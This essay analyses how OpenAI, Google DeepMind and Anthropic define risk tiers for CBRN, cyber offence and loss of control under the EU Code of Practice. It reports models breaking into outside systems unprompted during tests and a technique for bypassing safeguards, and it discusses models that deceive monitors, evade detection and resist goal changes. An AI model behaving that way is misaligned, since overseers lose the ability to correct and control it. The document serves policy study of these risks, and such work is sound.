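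The draft's term "unacceptable" was confusing because a provider could sometimes release a model that had reached an unacceptable tier. METR explained in its first template that the risk at such a tier would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures".

The drafters' two examples showed that the term covered two different things. In one, a model could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation. The provider had to have very strong security in place before its model reached that tier, and the drafters noted that such security did not yet exist. In the other, a model sabotaged the development of later models, for instance by poisoning their training data. No model was ever supposed to reach that tier, and the safeguards were there to prevent it.

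The final wording avoids the confusion and fits the first example well. It fits the second less well because that tier describes what a model does rather than what it can do. A provider would now have to start from a model's ability to sabotage later models and add its tendency to do so as a further condition.

But the final text also drops the draft's useful requirement that a provider describe in advance the circumstances in which it would stop. A provider can now write a series of tiers, each with a longer list of safeguards, without ever saying at what point no safeguard would be enough. Measure 4.2 still forbids it to proceed if the risks are unacceptable, but it can put off deciding what would make a risk unacceptable until it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

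### Who sets the pass mark?

The main objection to this approach is that the company that wants to release a model also decides how safe it has to be. A provider under pressure from competitors has a reason to choose criteria that are easy to meet, and the Code sets no upper limit on the risk.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a different approach for AI regulation in general. A public authority would first set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions under which it applies, and statistical tests would then show whether a system stays within that limit. They see the first step as a value judgement and the second as engineering, and they think current practice mixes the two. They take aviation as their model, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour.

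Levy and Perl's statistical method would not work for most of the Code's risks. It measures how often a system fails when its inputs vary at random, and they demonstrate it on an automatic braking system and explicitly exclude deliberate attacks. Much of the risk from CBRN and cyber offence comes from people who search for the one request that works, and there is no record of failures comparable to aviation's from which to estimate how often they will succeed. Still, the argument about who should decide doesn't depend on the method, because a public authority could set tiers or a minimum safety margin without giving a probability.

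#### What fixing the criteria in advance achieves

Writing the criteria down in advance makes it harder for a provider to loosen them quietly just before a launch. The AI Office receives the full Framework, and every update must come with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. If a provider moved a tier from 60% to 70% a week before a model scored 65%, an official who saw the update would have reason to question the change. Hugging Face, which criticised other parts of the March draft, welcomed its acceptance criteria because they made the process behind release decisions more transparent.

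The Code also requires a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so a provider whose tiers are much weaker than its competitors' would have to explain why. Independent evaluators normally test the model too, so the provider doesn't fully control the evidence, though it decides what the evidence has to show. Those evaluators have no vote on the release. The provider must state in its Framework whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision, but it can state that none do.

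The text of the Code weakens the reply in two ways, the first of which concerns timing. A provider must have its Framework in place at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but the Code doesn't specify whether this also applies to updates. The provider has five business days to send an update to the AI Office. If the two-week rule covers only the original Framework, a provider could loosen a tier on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and tell the AI Office on Friday, when the model would already be on sale.

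The other weakness is the safety margin, and it seems more serious. The Model Report must give details of the margins that the provider used, but nothing in the Code expressly requires the provider to fix their size beforehand. In the worked example, the provider could see the score of 48%, realise that a margin of 15 points would mean extra safeguards, and settle on 10 without changing its published tier. The Framework has to describe "how they will determine" whether risks are acceptable. This could reasonably be read to include the margin, but the provider could satisfy it with a general description and no number.

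Even without these gaps, fixing criteria in advance addresses only the concern that providers will move the pass mark at the last minute, since they may have set it too low to begin with.

#### What providers' criteria have looked like

Evidence from 2025 gives the objection some support. Late that year, the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks of several large developers with Measure 4.1. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly described their thresholds in words. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds had no clear link to particular tests. None of the three had explained in detail how it had set its thresholds, and Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN.

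xAI did give numbers. Its model was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, for example. But the Future of Life Institute found that the company had not linked its numbers to any scenario of harm or to particular safeguards. The figure also shows how often the model answers such questions, which is not the same as what it is able to do, so it would not be enough for a tier under the final Code. A provider can evidently satisfy the demand for measurable criteria without saying much about risk.

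These findings are a year old, and some of the companies wrote the documents before the Code was final. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published new versions in 2026, so the criteria keep changing. Frequent revision may be justified, since the Code requires Frameworks to keep up with the state of the art, and a company may revise its tiers to make them stricter. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, for instance, added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Determining whether a revision has made the test easier or harder requires comparing the old and new tiers for each risk, along with their safeguards.

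The AI Office could deal with the two gaps in the text without setting any limit on risk itself. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the drafters recommended regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. Such guidance could require providers to state the size of their safety margins in the Framework, and to wait two weeks between loosening a criterion and releasing a model that benefits from the change.

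## Tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk

The first of the four specified risks is that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents. The Code's definition, as published by the European Commission, includes cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers to entry for malicious actors or significantly increases the potential impact of an attack. Either can happen at any stage, from designing a weapon or material to using it.

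These two kinds of contribution require different tests. A provider has to look at what beginners can do with a model to find out whether it lowers the barriers. Testing whether it raises the impact also requires looking at what experts can do with it, since they could do some damage without it.

The Code's definition of this risk covers accidents, but the tiers that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published all concern weapons or deliberate misuse. A laboratory with peaceful aims could follow a model's bad advice and release something dangerous, and safeguards that look for malicious users wouldn't prevent that.

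### Who gets help, and with what

The table compares the tiers in OpenAI's framework (May 2026), version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026) and version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026). CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's short names for its two chemical and biological thresholds.

| Tier | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Mainly experts | Little that they couldn't do anyway | Public information or search engines |
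| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or complete the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | A world without generative AI |
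| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Make or obtain, and deploy, known weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | Develop and deploy novel weapons, potentially as harmful as COVID-19, without recruiting a world-leading specialist | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |

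Anthropic's policy is voluntary, but the company uses the same two thresholds in its Frontier Compliance Framework. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, confirms that the company uses this framework to comply with the Code.

OpenAI's Tier 2 and Anthropic's CB-1 both concern people with basic training and known weapons. CB-1 covers deploying the weapon as well as making it, and the weapon must be capable of catastrophic damage, while Tier 2 has no minimum scale. But Tier 2 requires the model to enable the novice to succeed, not just to help significantly as in CB-1, so it isn't clear which a model would reach first.

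Google DeepMind defines its levels mainly by the potential harm and the resources of the people involved, not by their skill. Its critical level could therefore cover a small group of experts who use a model to make a known weapon more harmful. The Code's reference to raising the potential impact covers exactly this case, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has a tier that clearly fits it. Their lower tiers are about novices, and their higher ones are mostly about novel weapons. A model that useful to experts would probably help novices too, so these companies might still place it in the lower tier, but they would then be choosing safeguards with novices in mind rather than experts.

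Outsiders can't tell where the critical level begins in Google DeepMind's definition. The company measures the help a model gives in "reference scenarios", but its framework doesn't list these or define "severe". The boundaries between OpenAI's tiers are also unclear in places. For instance, troubleshooting is an example for both Tier 1 and Tier 2, and the difference is roughly whether the help is as good as talking to an expert.

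### Why the baseline matters

How much a model helps someone depends on what that person could have done without it. OpenAI's baseline for Tier 2 is the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, and it stays fixed as public tools improve.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that novices can complete 20% of a set of harmless practice tasks with the tools of 2021, 45% with today's free AI models, and 50% with a new model. The uplift is 30 points against 2021 but only 5 against today's free models. A fixed baseline keeps small gains from going unnoticed as they add up. If a provider instead always compared its model with whatever was already public, each new model might add just 5 points and look harmless, even though novices had become far more capable over the years.

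It also has drawbacks. A provider that wants a comparison group has to recreate the conditions of 2021 for people who have since got used to AI, and this gets harder every year. The result is also a poor measure of how much releasing the model increases risk. In the example, anyone could already get 25 of the 30 points of uplift for free. The tier also no longer distinguishes between the leading models once they have all passed it.

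OpenAI's Tier 1 has no date in its baseline, so a model could fit two tiers at once. It could fit Tier 1 because it adds little to what people can now find with a search engine, and Tier 2 because it helps novices far more than anything from 2021 did. Presumably the higher tier applies, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is higher than OpenAI's for Tier 2, because the best models of 2023 were already capable chatbots. Some help that would count as uplift under Tier 2 therefore wouldn't count under CB-2.

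Google DeepMind compares its models with a world without generative AI, a fixed baseline much like OpenAI's fixed date. But when it decides whether the residual risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk. Its decision therefore still depends partly on a moving baseline. Google DeepMind's reasoning is sensible enough for a single release, but if every provider relied on it, the least careful provider would set the standard for all of them.

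### How a provider decides that a model has reached a tier

Providers cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so all the evidence is indirect. In principle, the best evidence comes from an uplift study, in which one group attempts a safe substitute task with the model and a similar group attempts it without the model. These studies are slow, so providers start with proxy tests, which are usually automated and measure skills an attacker would need.

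OpenAI decides in advance which scores would signal that a model may have reached a new tier. A low score can help rule out a tier, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it, since a model can answer questions very well without being able to guide a beginner through real laboratory work. OpenAI therefore also uses outside evaluations and expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, before making what it calls a "holistic judgment".

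Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 is an example. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards for general use. Only vetted users can access Mythos directly. Anthropic ran many of the tests on an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed.

| Proxy test | Threshold | Relevant result |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (CB-1) | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
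| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences (CB-2) | 75th percentile of 57 human specialists, then the best of them | Passed the first threshold |

In another CB-1 test, the model met all the criteria in only 1 of 10 cases, but Anthropic doubts that this test is a good proxy and plans to drop it. In the RNA test, people had two to three hours and the model had about two, with eight attempts. In one of those attempts, the model beat the best human at prediction. It also passed the threshold in the other automated test for CB-2. On proxy tests alone, Anthropic could fairly have argued that the model was close to CB-2 or had reached it.

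The results of the tests with people were more mixed. Experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

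Anthropic also ran a tabletop exercise with the Frontier Design Group. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

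Anthropic agrees with the organisers that the generalists largely overcame the expertise gap. This seems to count in favour of CB-2, which is about replacing scarce experts, but there were only five teams, and the specialists weren't necessarily world-leading. Seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model, but this is an untested opinion because every team had it. Anthropic also lists uplift trials among its evidence, but the detailed results it gives from human testing don't compare people with and without the model.

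Anthropic concluded that the model falls short of CB-2, mainly because it rarely produces new ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. The last reason is strong, because a model hasn't replaced an expert if the team still needs one to check its work. However, Anthropic suspects these weaknesses were worse in the version the experts tested than in the final model, which makes its conclusion a little less certain.

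MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the decision, encouraged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with people, and arrange independent risk assessments. An uplift study with a proper comparison group would be especially useful because it would measure a model's help more directly than expert ratings do.

### Which models have reached which tier

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It reached the same result for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, although it found the CB-2 judgement for Mythos 5 much less clear than before. Anthropic judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons.

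The CB-1 finding rests partly on positive evidence and partly on caution. In the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. Later in the card, it writes that it is hard to be fully confident, and that the test results support the view that the model "may" cross the threshold. High scores on virology tests are evidence, but they don't show that a beginner could succeed.

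This caution goes back to May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic says it may spend less time assessing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant protections are already in place.

Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was not a CB-2 model. OpenAI, by contrast, says that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under a rule like that, Mythos 5.1 might have counted as a CB-2 model.

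The CB-2 label changes less than one might expect, because Anthropic's own plan for CB-2 in its Responsible Scaling Policy is mainly to extend its existing protections to more kinds of biology request, and it has already done this for Mythos 5 and 5.1. For the whole industry, the policy recommends much stricter safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably, but Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard on its own.

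The newest Claude models have a similar arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic very probably still treats the underlying model as having at least CB-1 capabilities.

The OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks define tiers without assigning particular models to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, but a model's rating for another risk doesn't determine its CBRN tier.

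### Four kinds of weapon under one label

The Code treats CBRN as a single risk, but providers give its four parts very unequal attention. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and it prioritizes biological tests because it considers the potential harm greater. Its Tier 2 doesn't mention nuclear or radiological weapons, so a model that gave novices substantial help with a radiological weapon would not reach that tier as written.

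OpenAI has good reasons for treating nuclear weapons differently. Much of the necessary knowledge is classified, fissile material is very hard to obtain, and the company says that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. These reasons apply much less to radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and so don't need fissile material. OpenAI says it will keep working on both threats and consult national security experts about how to assess them.

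Anthropic's position is less clear. In December 2025, Anthropic said that its compliance framework covered all four kinds of threat. But CB-1 and CB-2 cover only chemical and biological weapons, and the Mythos 5.1 system card has no section on nuclear or radiological tests. The voluntary policy used to be broader, at least in name. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop CBRN weapons.

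Even chemical weapons get less attention than biological ones. All the automated tests in Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 cover biology, so its conclusions about chemical risk depend heavily on red-teaming by a few experts, who disagreed sharply.

Google DeepMind's levels apply to all four kinds of weapon, which fits the Code's definition better, but a single level for such different weapons gives testers little guidance on what to measure.

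The Code requires risk tiers for CBRN as a whole, not for each part, so a provider can arguably meet that requirement with tiers that mention only biology and chemistry. The provider must still analyse the whole CBRN risk before finding it acceptable. For nuclear weapons, a provider without access to classified work would have to rely largely on the argument that they are hard to build, whatever its model can do.

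## Tiers for cyber offence

The European Commission's published text defines cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". As with CBRN, the definition covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the impact they can achieve. Unlike the CBRN definition, which applies to attacks of any size, it apparently covers only attacks that are both large and sophisticated.

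### Attacks that a provider could leave out

On a literal reading of the Code, a provider could ignore a million crude phishing emails because the attack isn't sophisticated, and a break-in to one journalist's phone because it isn't large-scale. It could also ignore a simple ransomware attack on a single hospital. A hospital may be a critical system, but the words "including on critical systems" give an example of large-scale sophisticated attacks, not a second category.

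The cyber definition also leaves out accidents, which the CBRN definition includes. If a model broke into outside systems without anyone asking it to, as happened during cybersecurity tests in summer 2026, the provider would probably have to treat this as loss of control.

The literal reading is hard to defend for small attacks that add up. The Code lists "attack scaling" as one way a model can increase the impact, so a model that lets one gang run a thousand small attacks at once arguably enables a large one. Signatories also agree to interpret doubtful parts of Appendix 1 in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of the harm. A provider could more plausibly exclude a break-in to a single phone. It would still have to consider privacy and critical infrastructure when screening for other systemic risks, but the Code doesn't require tiers for risks it adds this way.

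Whether cyber harm counts as severe can depend on how a provider defines an incident. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A thousand thefts of $2 million each would total $2 billion, but they would meet this threshold only if OpenAI counted the whole campaign, rather than each victim, as one incident.

### Help for an attacker, or a model working alone

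| Tier | What the model can do | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Give help no better than public resources, or material technical help with active operations that use known methods | A human attacker with help |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Give small organisations substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | A human attacker, with much of the work automated |
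| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | The model alone |
| Google DeepMind, critical level | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | A human attacker with help |
| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help with active operations that use known techniques | A human attacker, whose input large operations still need |
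| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Carry out operations completely and autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities, and adapt to keep its access | The model alone |

OpenAI has a tier between help with known methods and full autonomy, which Anthropic lacks. A model that let a small gang do the work of a large one, but still needed some supervision, would reach OpenAI's Tier 2 and could stay in Anthropic's Tier 1. But the Code's definition covers lowering the barriers to attack, which a model can do long before it can work alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for the bottlenecks in an attack where AI would help most, and OpenAI's Tier 2 takes a similar approach.

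The top tiers differ too. OpenAI's Tier 3 requires only one of two conditions, so a model that can exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems reaches it even if it can't plan a campaign. Anthropic's Tier 2 seems to require all three of autonomy, new offensive capabilities and adaptability.

Google DeepMind defines its only cyber level by the harm, without specifying the attacker's skill or resources. For CBRN, it also has a lower "tracked" level, which triggers a proportionate response when harm could be significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research institute GovAI, calls the tracked level good practice and recommends it to other companies. The company has no tracked level for cyber offence, and its framework treats a model's risk as acceptable if the model reaches no level. A model that made significant but not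 severe cyberattacks easier could therefore pass without any assessment of its residual risk. The Code is stricter, because staying below a tier isn't enough by itself to make a model's risk acceptable.

The distinction between AI helping an attacker and AI acting alone is also becoming less clear in practice. Anthropic's June 2026 analysis of real misuse found that attackers were using AI in later, more complex stages of their operations and that attacks were becoming more autonomous. The company concluded that the old ways of telling high-risk attackers from low-risk ones no longer work as well, because AI can now link many parts of an attack together.

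### How providers measure cyber skills

None of the six tier definitions contains a number, unlike the example tier in METR's template, with its eight-hour hacking challenges. Providers mostly rely on three kinds of test:

- In a capture-the-flag task, testers hide a secret on a computer, and the model passes if it retrieves it.
- In a simulated network, the model has to get from an entry point to a target through a series of linked machines. This comes closest to a whole operation, although a simulation may have no staff who notice the intruder and respond.
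- In a discovery test, the model searches real software for flaws, and may also have to show that an attacker could use them.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 describes several tests from 2026, all run with safeguards off. One, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Developers have already fixed these flaws, but the model receives a vulnerable version along with the fix. The test divides the path from a crash to full control into 16 steps and gives credit for partial progress.

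Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on each flaw five times in each of two set-ups. In the first, the model made one uninterrupted attempt and completed an average of 11.80 steps. In the second, the testing software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped early, and the average rose to 12.61. The model took full control in 222 of the 410 runs (54%).

The gain from such a simple instruction shows how easily a test can understate what a model can do. For this reason, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound. The Code requires testers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers would, which is a high standard if those attackers work for a state. For ExploitBench, Anthropic used the benchmark's standard software. This makes results easier to compare, but a skilled attacker might get more out of the model with custom tools.

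Two other tests compare Mythos 5.1 with earlier models:

| Result | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working attacks in 250 attempts | 245 (98.0%) | 221 (88.4%) | 131 (52.4%) |
| Open-source software: attempts that found a flaw | 78.7% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Open-source software: attempts with the top score | 17 | 13 | 4 |

In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an older Claude model found, and the test leaves out some of the browser's defences. The 98% score therefore overstates what the model could do to someone using Firefox normally. The open-source test is harder because the model gets fully patched software and no hints about where the flaws are. It covers about 830 starting points in 228 projects. Mythos 5.1 found something in most attempts but took control of the program, which earns the top score, in only about 2% of them.

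The three models are about equally good at finding flaws, but the two Mythos models are much better than Opus 5 at exploiting them. A tier based only on finding flaws would therefore miss most of the difference between them.

The tests provide less evidence about Anthropic's Tier 2. None of them includes a defender who reacts, so they can't show whether a model would adapt to keep its access. The Firefox test also has almost no room left to show improvement, and Anthropic has dropped another test, CyberGym, because scores had become too high to be informative.

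### Which models have reached which tier

Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is "getting closer to Tier 2" but places it in Tier 1, mainly because the company has "yet to see novel offensive capability". This presumably means new methods of attack, because the model did take control of patched programs through flaws that nobody had pointed out to it. Under OpenAI's definitions, the same results would probably put Mythos 5.1 in at least Tier 2, which includes automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.

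OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which doesn't use the numbered tiers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the framework's High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical risk, which match Tiers 2 and 3 for CBRN almost word for word. GPT-6 Astra is therefore very probably a Tier 3 model for cyber offence. If so, it has reached the highest cyber tier in OpenAI's framework of May 2026, and the Code would require OpenAI to define a higher one. Google DeepMind would have to do the same once one of its models reached its single level.

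A model can reach OpenAI's top tier, Critical, by meeting any one of its conditions, and OpenAI sometimes treats a threshold as crossed when it can't rule out that the model has crossed it. GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating and Mythos 5.1's Tier 1 rating from Anthropic therefore don't show that Astra is much better at hacking.

#### Restrictions on access

Although Mythos 5.1 is only in Tier 1, Anthropic judged its test results strong enough to justify extra safeguards. Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, has a two-stage filter. The first stage monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests.

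The filter consistently triggers on Anthropic's cyber tests, so Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on them. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8. That conclusion depends on the filter, which Anthropic describes as extremely difficult but not impossible to bypass.

In September 2026, Anthropic recommended that security professionals who needed fewer restrictions apply to use Opus 5 through its Cyber Verification Program, with Mythos 5.1 to follow. By the time Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, organisations could apply directly for the newest Mythos model.

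The US government imposed a stricter limit than any of these. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the two models returned on 1 July after US export controls prompted by a technique for bypassing the safeguards. A new filter in Fable 5 blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. Mythos 5 was presumably in Tier 1 as well, since the stronger Mythos 5.1 still is. The lower tier evidently didn't reassure the US government, and a capability tier doesn't measure weaknesses in the safeguards.

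### Defenders need the same skills

The Firefox test came out of defensive work. Anthropic developed it with Mozilla, the browser's maker, from crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in version 147, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in version 148. An attacker who found the same flaws first could have used them against Firefox users. As the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out, a skill such as finding vulnerabilities helps both attackers and defenders.

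A filter that blocks this skill can therefore leave software less safe. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use, and handles each group differently. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code, which helps people check their own programs. But Anthropic has given the filter a wider safety margin than before because the model is more capable, and it accepts that the filter will block some harmless work, which could include a small company's security questions.

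Vetting users lets some legitimate users keep access, but a volunteer who maintains important software may never apply. A provider can also offer the skill in a narrower form. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1, scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. It is available to all of Anthropic's Enterprise customers, though this again favours organisations over individuals.

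The Code gives providers no method for weighing these drawbacks. It requires them to determine whether the risk is acceptable, not whether the benefits outweigh it. However, it lists the "offence-defence balance" among the sources of systemic risk, so a provider can reasonably count defensive use to the extent that it makes attacks less likely to succeed. To do this convincingly, the provider would need evidence of how much the model helps defenders, and tests of exploitation measure only how much it helps attackers.

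### The harm depends on how quickly others make repairs

Even a very capable model can do little with a flaw that everyone has fixed. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Anthropic's draft system for rating ways round a model's safeguards uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A model that found it before then would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it today counts as no gain because ordinary scanning tools and existing models can do so.

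How quickly owners fix a flaw can matter as much as the model's skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that owners fix 10% of affected machines within a day of learning about a flaw and 80% within two weeks. Attackers who need two weeks to exploit the flaw can still reach 20% of the machines, and if a model cuts that time to one day, they can reach 90%. But if owners fixed 95% of machines on the first day, attackers with the same model could reach only 5%.

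The model's test scores and its tier would be the same in either case. A provider that accepts a cyber risk because it expects quick repairs therefore needs evidence of how quickly people make them, especially in critical infrastructure, where operators may be unable to shut down equipment for an update. The provider also has little control over the speed of repairs. A model that finds flaws in most of the projects it examines could easily produce more reports than small volunteer teams can handle.

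Google DeepMind's advice on protecting its models from theft relies partly on this kind of adaptation. The company accepts that well-resourced states might want a model at its critical cyber level, but it considers the highest levels of security probably unnecessary because automated defence and changes in society could limit the harm after a theft. This may be right in the long run, but in the first weeks the thieves could already be using the model while defenders were still finding flaws, writing fixes and persuading everyone to install them.

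## Tiers for loss of control

Samwald and colleagues define loss of control as the risk of "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". For the other three risks, the Code describes something harmful that a model might enable, such as an attack on critical infrastructure. The definition of loss of control includes no attacker, victim, weapon or amount of damage, so read literally it covers a model that ignores its operators for a few hours and harms nobody.

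A provider therefore has to work out for itself what harm it is trying to prevent. OpenAI adds two kinds of behaviour to the definition: evading a developer's or user's controls, and acting autonomously in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The list of crimes, which follows Californian law, makes the risk more concrete, but OpenAI offers these only as examples, so milder cases could still count.

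### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The Code's list of risk sources includes capabilities and propensities that could lead to loss of control. The capabilities include self-reasoning (which covers a model's ability to detect that it is being tested), self-replication, self-improvement and automating AI research. The propensities include misalignment with human intent or values, a model's resistance to changes in its goals, and power-seeking. Deception is listed as both, because a model may be able to deceive people but rarely do so.

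This makes the rule in Measure 4.1 awkward, since tiers must describe capabilities and may leave out propensities. The rule works fairly well for CBRN and cyber offence, where the intention comes from a user. A provider with millions of users can assume that some of them will try to cause harm, so the model's ability is a reasonable guide to the risk. With loss of control, both the ability and the tendency to cause harm belong to the model. A tier based only on capability would treat two models the same if they were equally good at deceiving their operators, even if one did so a thousand times as often as the other.

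It seems more cautious to define the tier by capability alone and consider propensities afterwards, when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code allows this approach. If the definition also included a propensity, a model might reach the tier only if it could deceive its monitors and also tended to do so. The provider could then use a few reassuring tests of behaviour to keep a very capable model out of the tier and do without that tier's safeguards.

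### How the providers define their levels

| Level | What the model can do, or has done |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks, but below expert level; shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out; deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Matches a human expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably avoid detection by a variety of evaluation methods |
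| OpenAI, Tier 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods; monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level for stealth and situational awareness | Knows enough about its setting, and can get round basic oversight well enough, that the company can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |
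| Google DeepMind, critical level for research acceleration | Has helped to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Google DeepMind, critical level for research automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Anthropic, AI research threshold | Doubles the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, for example by fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |

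OpenAI defines its tiers for loss of control by capability. They describe what a model can do if someone instructs it or gives it an incentive, but not how often it would do so otherwise. Each tier combines skill at ordinary work with skill at deception, and a model apparently has to meet both conditions. In OpenAI's top tiers for CBRN and cyber offence, a model needs to meet only one of two conditions.

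OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for risks related to AI self-improvement, but none of the three tiers mentions AI research or self-improvement. OpenAI may be referring to its Preparedness Framework, which has treated self-improvement as a separate category, but a reader of the EU summary can't tell where the firmer tiers are.

Google DeepMind separates the ability to undermine control from the ability to do AI research. The lower of its two kinds of level, the tracked level, marks the point where risks from misalignment may begin. It includes a kind of safety margin, because a model reaches it as soon as the company can no longer rule out the danger. However, the GovAI commentary on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition "notably vague" and finds it unclear which tests would determine whether a model has reached the level.

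In September 2025, Google DeepMind's framework still had a separate set of critical levels for misalignment. Version 3.1 has none, so only the research levels now trigger the company's strictest process for this risk.

Anthropic has one threshold for AI research and another for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The second involves both a propensity of the model and how people use it. Much of Anthropic's assessment is in its Risk Reports. In the first, published in February 2026, Anthropic assessed its models' capabilities and safeguards together.

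Two hypothetical models show how differently these schemes work. Model A is as good at AI research as any human team and costs about the same, and people can easily follow what it is doing. Model B is a mediocre researcher, but it is very good at recognising its situation and hiding what it does.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Too skilled for Tier 1, too easy to monitor for Tier 2 | Too deceptive for Tier 1, not skilled enough for Tier 2 |
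| Google DeepMind | Reaches the automation level, but not the tracked level | Reaches the tracked level only |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | May reach it | Doesn't reach it |

Neither model fits clearly into OpenAI's tiers. Google DeepMind would notice both, for different reasons. Anthropic's research threshold would not cover Model B, so the company would have to deal with it under its other threshold or in a Risk Report.

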